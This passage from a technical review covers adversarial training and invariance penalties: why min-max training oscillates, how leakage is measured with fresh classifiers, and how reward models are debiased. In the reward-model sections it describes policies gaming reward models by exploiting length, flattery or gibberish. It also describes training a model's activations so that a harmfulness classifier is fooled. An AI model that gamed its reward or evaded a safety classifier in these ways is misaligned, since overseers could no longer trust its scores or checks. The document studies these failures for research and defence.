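The simplest example gives each player one number. The model chooses $x$ to make $xy$ small, and the adversary chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone. If both move at once with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta x$$

Each step is at right angles to the line joining the current point to the solution, so by Pythagoras' theorem it multiplies the squared distance by $1 + \eta^2$. At $\eta = 0.1$, 100 steps multiply the distance by $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. At $\eta = 0.01$, the distance still grows by 5% over 1,000 steps.

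If the players instead take turns, so that the adversary responds to the new $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant. The point $(x, y)$ then goes around an ellipse about once every 63 steps without converging. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) give the many-variable version of both results in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*.

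Adding a small quadratic penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}x^2$ to the model's loss and subtracting $\tfrac{\rho}{2}y^2$ from the adversary's score restores convergence if $\rho$ is at least about half the step size $\eta$. A simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance by $(1 - \eta\rho)^2 + \eta^2$. With $\eta = \rho = 0.1$, the distance falls to 61% of its starting value in 100 steps. With the same step size and $\rho = 0.04$, the players still spiral outwards. Penalising only the adversary also works if $\rho$ is larger than $\eta$.

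Gradient reversal comes close to this game once the model is nearly invariant. Take a linear classifier with weight $w$ and two equally common groups whose average activations differ by $m$. When $w$ and $m$ are small, the classifier's advantage over guessing is approximately

$$V \approx \tfrac14\, m w - \tfrac18\, s^2 w^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the activations. The first term is the xy game. The second is a quadratic penalty on the adversary, which cross-entropy supplies for free. It is weak when the activations hardly vary in the direction that the classifier reads.

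GANs have the same weakness. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a case where the real data all sit at one point, so they have no spread to damp the oscillation. The generator also produces a single point, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin. When the generator reaches the right point, the line is at its steepest and nothing flattens it, so the generator overshoots and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that penalising the discriminator's slope makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution.

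### When these games converge

For larger networks, the usual approach is to look at training close to a solution. There, one step multiplies the small remaining error by a matrix $I + \eta J$, where $J$ describes how the players' updates change with their parameters. An eigenvalue $-a \pm bi$ of $J$ describes a pull towards the solution of strength $a$ combined with a rotation of strength $b$. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, show that simultaneous steps converge if every eigenvalue has $a > 0$ and

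$$\eta < \frac{2a}{a^2 + b^2}$$

In ordinary minimisation $J$ is symmetric, so $b$ is always zero. In the xy game $a$ is zero, and no step size makes training converge. Most adversarial training falls between these two cases, and a solution may be stable only at a very small step size.

*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of analysis to gradient reversal, treating it as a game between the method's three parts. One small example in the paper has eigenvalues of about $-3 \pm 99i$. The imaginary part, which produces the rotation, lowers the limit on the learning rate from 0.67 to about 0.0006 (the paper prints 0.0062, but its formula gives the smaller number). In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the Adam optimiser diverged at learning rates above 0.001, and plain gradient descent was more stable.

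Taking turns helps much more here than in the xy game. Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that the objective curves upwards for the model and downwards for the adversary. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the strongest curvature or coupling to the weakest curvature. Near the solution, they guarantee that the error shrinks by a factor of $e$ about every $4\kappa^2$ simultaneous steps or $2\kappa$ alternating steps. If $\kappa$ is 100, that is 40,000 simultaneous steps or 200 alternating steps. Gradient reversal normally uses simultaneous steps, since one backward pass updates both the model and the adversary.

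Giving the adversary a higher learning rate than the model can also help. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, consider solutions where, at least locally, the adversary has a strict best response and the model is at a strict minimum of the resulting worst-case loss. They prove that each such solution is stable once the ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the model's exceeds some finite value, and that other kinds of solutions become unstable when the ratio is large enough. The xy game has no strict best response at its solution, so no ratio helps. In the 2018 GAN example, neither extra discriminator steps nor separate learning rates stopped the cycling.

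All these results assume that the objective is smooth and that training starts close to a solution. Acuna and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail in practice and is hard to check. It mattered in a GAN experiment. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, proved that their loss converges locally if training penalises the discriminator's slope on real data. In practice, training with that penalty diverged early, and varying its strength from 0.1 to 100 made no difference. Early in training the generated images were far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images did little to control the discriminator on generated ones. Penalising the slope on generated images as well made training stable.

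Adversarial training is not always unstable. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a min-max method whose gradients shrank smoothly throughout training, even at a learning rate of 0.1. That test used one pair of digit datasets, so it shows only that stable training is possible.

### Why a confident classifier gives little gradient

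Even without oscillation, gradient reversal can fail to change the model. The classifier converts a number, its *logit*, into a probability $p$ that the feature is present. If $c$ is the true value, 0 or 1, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is $p - c$. This gradient has size 0.5 when the classifier gives each answer 50% probability, but only 0.01 when it gives the right answer 99%. The activations that reveal the feature most clearly therefore get the smallest gradients.

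The gradient that reaches the activations is $(p - c)$ times the classifier's weights. Confident classifiers tend to have larger weights, so the gradient shrinks less than $(p - c)$ does as confidence grows. For activations one unit from a linear classifier's boundary, the gradient is about a sixth of its maximum at 99% confidence, but about a three-hundredth at 99.99%.

*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) noted that the discriminator converges quickly early in training and the gradient vanishes. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (LIRA), Easley and Farquhar (2025) describe a version of their method that trains a classifier to convergence on a language model's activations, freezes it, and trains the model to lower the classifier's probability that a harmful instruction is harmful. It then retrains the classifier and repeats the process. They report in an appendix,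 without giving numbers, that alternating these phases worked better than gradient reversal, and they suggest the vanishing gradient as a possible reason.

Their explanation is incomplete, because the loss they describe also saturates. The gradient of a probability with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is again about 0.01 at 99% confidence. The two losses differ much more when the classifier is wrong. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the logit for several losses when the feature has two values.

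| What the model's loss encourages | Classifier 99% sure and right | Classifier unsure | Classifier 99% sure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the classifier's cross-entropy (gradient reversal) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Predicting the wrong label (inverted labels) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Predicting 50:50 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49, towards 50:50 |
| Raising the prediction's entropy | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05, towards 50:50 |
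| Lowering the probability of the right answer (Easley and Farquhar) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Gradient reversal pushes hardest on examples that already fool the classifier. The phased method barely pushes on those examples, and it also starts each phase with a fully trained classifier. Either difference could explain its better results.

### Signal inversion and lagging adversaries

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so under gradient reversal the model can keep improving its objective by making the classifier more confidently wrong. The activations then still reveal the feature, but with the labels reversed. Swapping the answers of a binary classifier that is wrong 99% of the time makes it right 99% of the time. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023) changes its adversarial loss to avoid leaking "flipped sensitive attributes".

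Inverted labels solve the vanishing gradient problem but also reward the model for making the classifier confidently wrong. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* warns that they cause oscillation when the activations of both groups can change, because once the model fools the classifier, the classifier can respond by flipping the sign of its predictions. A 50:50 target avoids this reversal because the model does best when the classifier is unsure. *All-In-One Underwater Image Enhancement using Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2019) maximises entropy to similar effect, though the table shows that this gives much less gradient when the classifier is confident.

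A 50:50 target does not strengthen a weak adversary. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) explains that the gradients are weak if the adversary is too competent and uninformative if it isn't competent enough. A classifier that lags behind the model penalises an old way of encoding the feature while the model adopts a new one. In *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training* (2018), classifiers identified a private attribute with 52% to 54% accuracy at the end of adversarial training. New classifiers trained against the frozen encoders reached 64% to 74%, similar to the result of Elazar and Goldberg's experiment.

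### Remedies and what they fix

**Warm-up.** Ganin and colleagues wrote that stochastic gradient descent with their reversal layer converges to a saddle point, which the xy game shows it need not do. Their recipe does limit early instability by increasing the reversal strength during training. If $q$ is the fraction of training completed, the strength is

$$\lambda_q = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10q}} - 1$$

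This is 0 at the start, 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 halfway through. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) still uses the same schedule for medical scans. The underwater-image method instead trains the main network alone until it performs well enough on validation data, then adds the classifier. Warm-up protects useful features from an untrained classifier's noisy gradients, but it doesn't remove rotation near the solution.

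**Giving the adversary more steps, or retraining it to convergence,** reduces lag. With gradient reversal, it can also make the vanishing gradient worse, because a better classifier is more confident. It therefore works best with a loss that still has a gradient when the classifier is confident. Extra steps don't always help. The method in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) originally updated its generator several times per round, but replacing this with one-step gradient reversal gave about the same performance, trained faster and removed a setting.

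Training against several adversaries makes it harder for the model to evade one classifier by moving the forbidden information elsewhere, because it has to hide the feature from all of them. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, describes one method with a separate discriminator for each class and another with one for each block of the network. Coverage is still limited to the adversaries in the ensemble. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) calls the training discriminator a proxy for the unknown adversary that comes later. Adversaries that write prompts can also have limited coverage, because an attacker model can settle on a single strategy.

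Damping and better optimisers can both reduce oscillation. *Consensus optimisation*, from *The Numerics of GANs*, adds a penalty on the squared size of both players' gradients. In the xy game, this is exactly the quadratic penalty above. On a toy dataset of eight clusters, ordinary training still jumped between clusters after 20,000 steps, while consensus optimisation converged. Acuna and colleagues prefer second-order Runge-Kutta steps, which compute the gradient before and after a trial step, then move along the average of the two gradients. In the xy game, this reduces the growth over 100 steps from 64% to about 0.1%. In an adaptation task from synthetic to real images, it raised gradient reversal's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a newer adversarial method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, and training took 10,500 steps instead of 29,500.

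Damping and better optimisers help the players reach a solution, but they can't improve an adversary that is too weak to find the dependence. Gradient reversal has also oscillated in language models, where these optimisers have been tested much less.

### How fixed penalties stall

A penalty stalls when its gradient vanishes or when the task's gradient cancels it. Suppose that $x$ measures the model's dependence on the feature, the task loss is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2$. Training converges to $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 9$ leaves a tenth of the original dependence, and no finite $\lambda$ removes all of it. An adversarial objective with a finite $\lambda$ has the same trade-off between task loss and dependence on the feature. Increasing $\lambda$ also makes the loss steeper, so gradient descent on this example is stable only for step sizes below $2/(1+\lambda)$.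 This limit falls from 2 without the penalty to about 0.02 at $\lambda = 100$.

MMD with a Gaussian kernel can also have a vanishing gradient. For two tight groups of activations a distance $d$ apart, the gradient that moves them together is proportional to $d\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is largest when $d$ equals the kernel width $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, the gradient is about 30,000 times smaller for groups 5 units apart than for groups 1 unit apart. The penalty therefore gives almost no gradient when the feature is easiest to read, as with a confident classifier. A wider kernel gives a stronger gradient at large distances but little gradient for small differences, so one fixed width can't suit the whole of training.

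A distribution penalty is zero if every activation is the same, and only the task loss prevents this collapse. In *Learning Invariant Representations using Inverse Contrastive Loss*, Akash, Lokhande and colleagues (2021) studied what happens before collapse is complete. They trained networks to encode the style of handwritten digits, such as slant and thickness, without encoding which digit it was. One penalty they used was the compression term from Moyer and colleagues' bound, which pulls all activations together regardless of the digit. At moderate weights, it brought the activations for different digits closer together. At high weights, the activations either collapsed altogether or formed small, tight clusters, often with one digit per cluster. These clusters were close together, but a new classifier could separate them more easily than before.

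With no invariance penalty, a classifier trained afterwards identified the digit 46% of the time. With four existing penalties, including two forms of MMD, it did so 50% to 61% of the time. With an adversarial method, the rate was 48%, but it varied too much between runs to distinguish from the rate with no penalty. Some of the penalties also differed little from no penalty, but the worst clearly made the digit easier to recover.

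Akash and colleagues propose an inverse contrastive loss that pulls together examples with different digits and pushes apart examples with the same digit. The pull grows with distance, and the push is strongest between close neighbours, so the loss discourages both clusters and collapse. Classifier accuracy fell to 32%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. Reconstruction error rose from 12.1 to 16.6, so the network also lost some of the information it should have kept.

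**Conflict with the task.** Paired penalties can avoid the kernel problem by directly comparing two versions of the same input, but their gradients can still oppose the task's gradients. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained image classifiers with a penalty on the difference between activations for a clean image and an adversarially altered copy. The penalty and the classification loss pushed more than 40% of the parameters in opposite directions.

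That figure is less alarming than it seems, because two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half of the parameters. A more informative test split the penalty into one part that moves the altered image's activations towards the clean ones and another that moves the clean activations towards the altered ones. Training on only the second part conflicted strongly with the task, because it pulls good representations towards corrupted ones. Waseda and colleagues removed this part with a *stop-gradient*, which treats the clean activations as constants.

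Removing the conflict did not reliably improve the model. In one network, the cosine similarity between the two gradients rose from 0.06 to 0.68, but accuracy under attack fell from 46.5% to 45.2%. The network also used the same normalisation statistics for clean and altered images, whose activations have different distributions. With both the stop-gradient and separate statistics, accuracy rose to 49.3% under attack and from 82.9% to 85.5% on clean images.

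Consistency training for language models usually has a built-in stop-gradient because its targets come from the original model. So neither BCT nor ACT directly pulls the clean response towards the wrapped one. But the model uses the same parameters for both prompts, so training on one can still change its response to the other. Activation matching can also diverge in practice.

### Compute and tuning

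Gradient reversal needs the least computation of the adversarial methods because it adds only a small classifier and no extra pass through the main network. A second-order Runge-Kutta step needs two gradient computations, but in Acuna and colleagues' implementation it took less than twice as long, so training for fewer steps also saved time overall. Searching for perturbations takes much more computation. Waseda and colleagues used ten search steps per batch, each with a forward and backward pass, so the search alone takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary update.

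Retraining a classifier takes less compute per step than a perturbation search, but it is easy to leave out when adding up the total. Easley and Farquhar's runs took from under a minute to a few hours on four Google TPU chips. Their counts of training sequences exclude those used to train the classifier.

For small batches, MMD takes little compute compared with a pass through a large network. With 128 examples from each group, it needs about 33,000 similarities between activations. BCT needs one recorded answer per clean prompt and then takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. ACT needs the frozen model's activations, which developers can store or recompute.

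Penalties still need tuning, but they have fewer settings than adversarial training. MMD needs a weight and a kernel width, and activation matching needs a choice of layers. Waseda and colleagues set their penalty's weight to 30 for one network and 100 for a larger one. Adversarial training adds choices about the adversary's size, learning rate, number of steps and warm-up schedule, and the best value of each can depend on the others.

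Developers also often lack the data to tune these choices. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) adapted emotion classifiers to new languages without using any labels from the new language. For gradient reversal, it tried four warm-up schedules for each pair of datasets and chose between them by accuracy on the original language. The adapted models did 8.2 percentage points worse on average than models with no adaptation. Another method, which also uses gradient reversal but reuses the emotion classifier as the adversary, did 5.0 points better than no adaptation after a search over the same number of settings, so the poor result doesn't count against min-max training in general. But accuracy on the original language was not enough to tell whether a schedule was harming performance on the new one. A penalty's weight is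 just as hard to choose when the developer has no examples of the cue or trigger that the model will meet later.

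## Experiments on removing a labelled attribute

When every training example has a label for the forbidden feature, researchers can compare an adversary and a fixed penalty using the same data and the same test. They usually use the *fresh-classifier test*, in which they freeze the trained model and train a new classifier to predict the feature from its activations. If the new classifier does better than guessing on held-out examples, the activations still contain the feature. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly used small networks. More recent work applies similar methods to *reward models*, the learned models that score a language model's responses during safety training.

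### Demographic traits in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 why the adversary's accuracy is a poor guide to whether an attribute has been removed. They trained a small recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a deleted emoji or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The forbidden features were the race, gender and age of the tweet's author. The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and wording, so they partly reflect dialect. Every label was balanced, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

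With gradient reversal, the classifier used in training ended up within about four points of chance in every setting. A fresh classifier with the same architecture did better.

| Task | Trait | Fresh classifier, no adversary | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
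| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the excess over chance in the first row, but only 16% in the third. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because fresh classifiers also recovered the traits from tweets that the network had trained on, with 58% to 64% accuracy. Rare words explain part of the gap, because the network had seen them too seldom to change how it represented them. The tweets on which the fresh classifiers consistently got the author's race right contained rarer words.

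Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. Using five adversaries at once lowered the recovery of race from the sentiment network to 54.8%, but the network learned nothing about sentiment for the first five epochs. With ten adversaries, it never learned the task. Neither periodically resetting the adversary's weights nor adding layers to it helped.

In another test, one racial group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. Adversarial training with the standard adversary cut recovery of race from 73.5% to 60.6%, but larger adversaries cut it only to between 64% and 69%. The fresh classifier still trained on balanced tweets. Otherwise it could have guessed race from sentiment alone, and the test would have shown a leak even if race had been fully removed from the network.

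### Census and credit records

In the same year, Moyer and colleagues compared their mutual-information penalty with an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues, which uses gradient reversal, and with the variational fair autoencoder, which uses an MMD penalty. They used two standard datasets. Adult has census records for 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 without encoding their gender. German has credit records for 1,000 people, and the task is to predict whether someone is a good credit risk without encoding their age.

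On the Adult dataset, a newly trained three-layer classifier recovered gender with 77.6% accuracy from the network trained with the new penalty, against 88.8% for the adversarial method. Always guessing the larger group gives 67.5%. Accuracy on the main task was 84.2% with the new penalty and 83.1% with the adversarial method. Moyer and colleagues concluded from these results and their derivation that adversarial training is unnecessary for learning invariant representations.

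The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The MMD penalty is also fixed, yet it leaked almost as much gender information as the adversarial method (88.2%). The result therefore favours one particular penalty over the other two methods, and even with that penalty, gender could be predicted with accuracy ten points above guessing.

Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and their network and its adversary became stuck in poor solutions. They note that they may have built a stronger fresh classifier by accident. They did reproduce the published figure for the MMD method when they used logistic regression as the fresh classifier. They also accept that an optimal adversary would do as well as their penalty, and that an adversary may be easier to train in some cases.

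Chevalley and colleagues later used the same two datasets to test their MMD penalty, which compares mixed batches. They list gender as the forbidden feature in both. The table gives the accuracy of the fresh classifiers in each study, so lower is better.

| Method | Adult, Moyer and colleagues | Adult, Chevalley and colleagues | German, Moyer and colleagues | German, Chevalley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
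| Always guessing the larger group | 67.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| Gradient reversal (Xie and colleagues) | 88.8% | 67.7% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Adversary with an entropy target | – | 65.5% | – | 72.7% |
| MMD penalty (fair autoencoder) | 88.2% | 67.0% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 77.6% | – | 69.8% | – |
| MMD penalty on mixed batches | – | 69.8% | – | 67.0% |

Neither family is consistently better. In the later study, the mixed-batch penalty leaked the most on Adult and the least on German. Results depend more on the study than on the family. On Adult, the gradient-reversal method's score differs by 21 points between the two studies, while all the methods in the later study fall within about 4 points of each other. The size of the representation may be one reason, since Moyer and colleagues described each person with 30 numbers and Chevalley and colleagues' own model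 used two.

Several scores are also lower than a classifier would get by always guessing the larger group. Such a score shows that the fresh classifier trained or generalised badly, so it can't show that one method removes the attribute more thoroughly than another. The German dataset is also too small to distinguish similar scores. If 200 people are held out for testing, the standard error on a score near 70% is about three points.

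On the German dataset, Chevalley and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 1 gave both the best task accuracy and the least leakage. Larger weights sometimes made gender easier to recover, an effect they call over-regularisation. In Akash and colleagues' digit experiments, heavy penalties squeezed the activations into small clusters that a new classifier could separate, which may explain this effect. A developer therefore can't assume that raising the weight increases invariance.

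### How a probe can misdirect removal

Adversarial removal and some editing methods rely on a classifier to locate the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can use the wrong features even under ideal conditions.

For example, suppose each person's activations are two numbers, $g$, which depends only on gender, and $p$, which depends only on profession. Two women have activations $(g, p)$ of $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and two men have $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The sign of $g$ always gives the gender, and each profession has one woman and one man. A probe that uses only $g$ classifies gender perfectly, and its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest person, is 1. Giving $g$ and $p$ equal weight raises the margin to 1.41, because $p$ agrees with gender for the two people nearest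 the first probe's boundary. Training that maximises the margin therefore gives $g$ and $p$ equal weight, and logistic regression approaches the same solution if it runs for long enough.

*Null-space projection* deletes the direction that the probe uses, which in the example replaces $p$ with $(p - g)/2$. A model that previously used only profession now gives gender equal weight. LEACE would avoid this error in the example because it uses the group means, which are equal for $p$. It leaves $p$ unchanged and replaces $g$ with $-p$. If profession and gender were correlated overall, LEACE would also remove some information about profession.

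For adversarial removal, Kumar and colleagues compare two encoders, one that ignores the forbidden feature and one that mixes some of it in. The adversary is equally accurate on both, but the mixed encoder has a larger margin on the main task. Under some further assumptions, the mixed encoder also has the better total loss, so training favors it. The proof assumes frozen features, linear layers and a margin-based loss.

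Their experiments drop those assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on three tasks. One was to detect when two sentences contradict each other without relying on negation words, and the others were tweet tasks like Elazar and Goldberg's. To measure reliance on the forbidden feature, they looked at the examples where its usual correlation with the label breaks down, such as contradictions without a negation word. The score is

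$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{model's accuracy on these examples}}{\text{clean model's accuracy on these examples}}\,\right|$$

where the clean model has trained only on examples that share one value of the feature. If the clean model gets 80% and the tested model 60%, the score is 0.25.

Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero, and it made no significant difference on the tweet tasks. When Kumar and colleagues applied it to a clean model, the model relied more on negation words. Null-space projection did more damage. When the feature and label were correlated, repeated projections reduced a clean contradiction classifier to chance accuracy. In a synthetic task, stopping the projections early to preserve accuracy left the classifier more reliant on the forbidden feature than before.

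These results also limit what the fresh-classifier test can show. If the feature and the label agree in 80% of examples, a fresh classifier can predict the feature with 80% accuracy using only legitimate information about the label. Even if the model does encode the feature itself, that doesn't prove the model uses it. The same problem weakens some of the evidence from *Amnesic Probing*, which used null-space projection to remove properties. Accuracy may drop after the projection because it also removes other information the model needs, since Kumar and colleagues saw such drops in models that never used the property.

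As an alternative, Kumar and colleagues suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the forbidden feature. This method doesn't require a probe, but the result depends on how well the pairs cover the feature.

### A penalty for length and flattery in reward models

A reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $r(x, y)$. It trains on pairs in which a person preferred one response, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$, and its loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model, called the *policy*, to write responses that score highly. If people tended to prefer longer or more flattering responses, the reward model may reward length and flattery even when they don't make a response better, and the policy will learn to write longer or more flattering responses to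 raise its score.

An early remedy, *ODIN* (2024), trained two scoring layers on the same activations. One learned to correlate with length and the other learned not to. Reinforcement learning then used only the second. This handles a single feature, whereas Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the MMD penalty to any labelled feature. They sort responses into bins, by length for example, and penalise differences between the bins' distributions of scores:

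$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. An unconditional version compares all responses, while a conditional version compares preferred and rejected responses separately. Each bin can contain few responses. For example, a batch of 128 pairs has 256 responses, so 30 length bins would average about nine each.

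To study flattery, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 1,727 examples in which the user suggests an answer and expresses doubt. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20%. After training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and reported the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

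| Reward model | Prompts for which all 50 responses had the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

This measure can make a small change look large. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a drop in that chance from 99.8% to about 97% would explain the fall from 93% to 20%. The policy had also learned the phrase from the preferred responses already, and training against a reward model whose scores didn't depend on the phrase would not discourage it. The figures therefore don't show how close either penalised reward model came to invariance. The unconditional result is also odd, because that version should have discouraged the phrase more strongly than the conditional one. If better responses score one point higher, it can equalise the average scores only by deducting 0.6 points for the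 phrase. The unconditional penalty may have been poorly enforced, or the reward model may have satisfied it by narrowing the gap between the scores of good and bad responses.

In this dataset, the user's suggested answer is also always correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment measures the removal of a stock phrase and doesn't test whether the model stops agreeing with false beliefs.

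Tests on reviews show that the penalty can reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that all the positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews or music in film reviews. On restaurant reviews, both the conditional and unconditional versions of the penalty reduced the bias for all three concepts tested and raised accuracy from 59–79% to 94–99%. On film reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias most, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional version raised accuracy to 88% but left more of the bias.

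For length, the penalised reward models gave better win rates at a given response length than an ordinary reward model combined with a direct deduction for length. The comparison is reasonably fair, since Wang and colleagues ran 60 models with the penalty and 56 without. At higher penalty weights, the reward models ranked shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues present this as reduced length bias, but a preference for short responses would also be a dependence on length.

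### An adversary that attacks the reward model

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) start without naming a forbidden feature. They train a language model as an adversary to write responses that the target reward model, $R_1$, scores highly and a second reward model, $R_2$, scores poorly. If $R_1$ scores a response above a threshold, the adversary's reward is $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, with $\lambda$ above 1. Below the threshold, the reward is much lower.

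They keep the attacks on which the two reward models disagree most and add about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected responses. An ordinary response to the same prompt is used as the preferred response, so nobody has to label the new pairs. They then retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat the attack.

The adversary found serious flaws in leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeds when the reward model scores the adversary's response above the ordinary one but the judge prefers the ordinary one. According to human judges, attacks succeeded in all of the sampled pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter model. Few researchers would have thought to list the features the adversary exploited as forbidden. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the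 prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Retraining on the attacks made reinforcement learning more stable. Policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Their peak quality rose only slightly in a synthetic test, so the main gain was protection against later decline. After two rounds of retraining, the same attack procedure no longer worked.

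Adding many more than 1,000 attacks lowered the policy's performance, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting because the attacks are so alike. Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, three times as long as ordinary training. The adversary also depends on disagreement between the reward models. If both overrate long answers to the same degree, it gains little by exploiting length. In the synthetic test, answers grew only a little longer with the retrained reward model, but the method does not guarantee this for any particular feature.

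### Comparing the two on reward models

The results of these two studies can't be used to rank their methods, because neither study tests the other's method and they use different training data and measures of success. Wang and colleagues compare their penalty with ordinary reward models and a length deduction. Bukharin and colleagues compare their adversarial method with averages of several reward models and with a method that adds responses from other prompts. The two methods also address different problems, since the penalty needs a label for a known feature and the adversary looks for unknown ones.

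An adversary that uses labels would be a closer match for the MMD penalty. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small network $q$ to predict a labelled attribute $b$, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's activations $H$ for both responses. The reward model then learns to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(H,b)}\big[\log q(b \mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(H)\,p(b)}\big[\log q(b \mid H)\big]$$

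The first average uses the true labels, and the second pairs activations with labels from other examples. Their difference is an upper bound on the mutual information if $q$ is accurate. The paper presents the method as information-theoretic, but it is adversarial by the definitions used here because $q$ and the reward model are trained alternately, with opposing objectives. As with other adversaries, a poor $q$ can make the penalty too low, and the penalty is zero if $q$ ignores the activations.

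Li and colleagues report better results than existing debiasing methods on length, flattery and formatting. They also criticise Wang and colleagues' penalty, which they describe as matching the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Such a penalty would make good and bad responses score alike, but the published formula instead matches scores across bins of the forbidden feature. The lost accuracy on film reviews still suggests that a milder form of this problem can occur.

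Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs of responses to the reward model's training data instead of using an adversary or a distribution penalty. Some pairs differ mainly in irrelevant ways and are labelled as ties. Others differ in one relevant quality, such as factual accuracy, which teaches the model to stay sensitive to that quality. The method resembles the matched pairs that Kumar and colleagues recommended, and it doesn't require a list of the irrelevant features.

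*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares a fixed scorer with an updated one on the same features, though neither trains for invariance. The scorer is a discriminator that learns to tell expert responses from a model's, and its score serves as the reward. One discriminator used only length and topic, and relied heavily on length. When the researchers froze it and trained a policy against it, the policy's response lengths moved away from the experts', yet the discriminator ended up ranking an expert's response above the policy's less than 10% of the time. An updated discriminator can learn to give such responses lower scores. According to the paper, the reward may still correlate with length, because imitating experts does not require length to be irrelevant.

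### Side effects of removing one bias

Simple corrections can work well on the feature they target. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses linear probes to subtract a bias from a reward model's scores. For one older reward model with a strong length bias, this cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark not used to train the probe.

A low correlation on a benchmark doesn't show how a policy will behave once it is trained on the corrected scores. To test this, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The deduction shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice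 questions stayed the same. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

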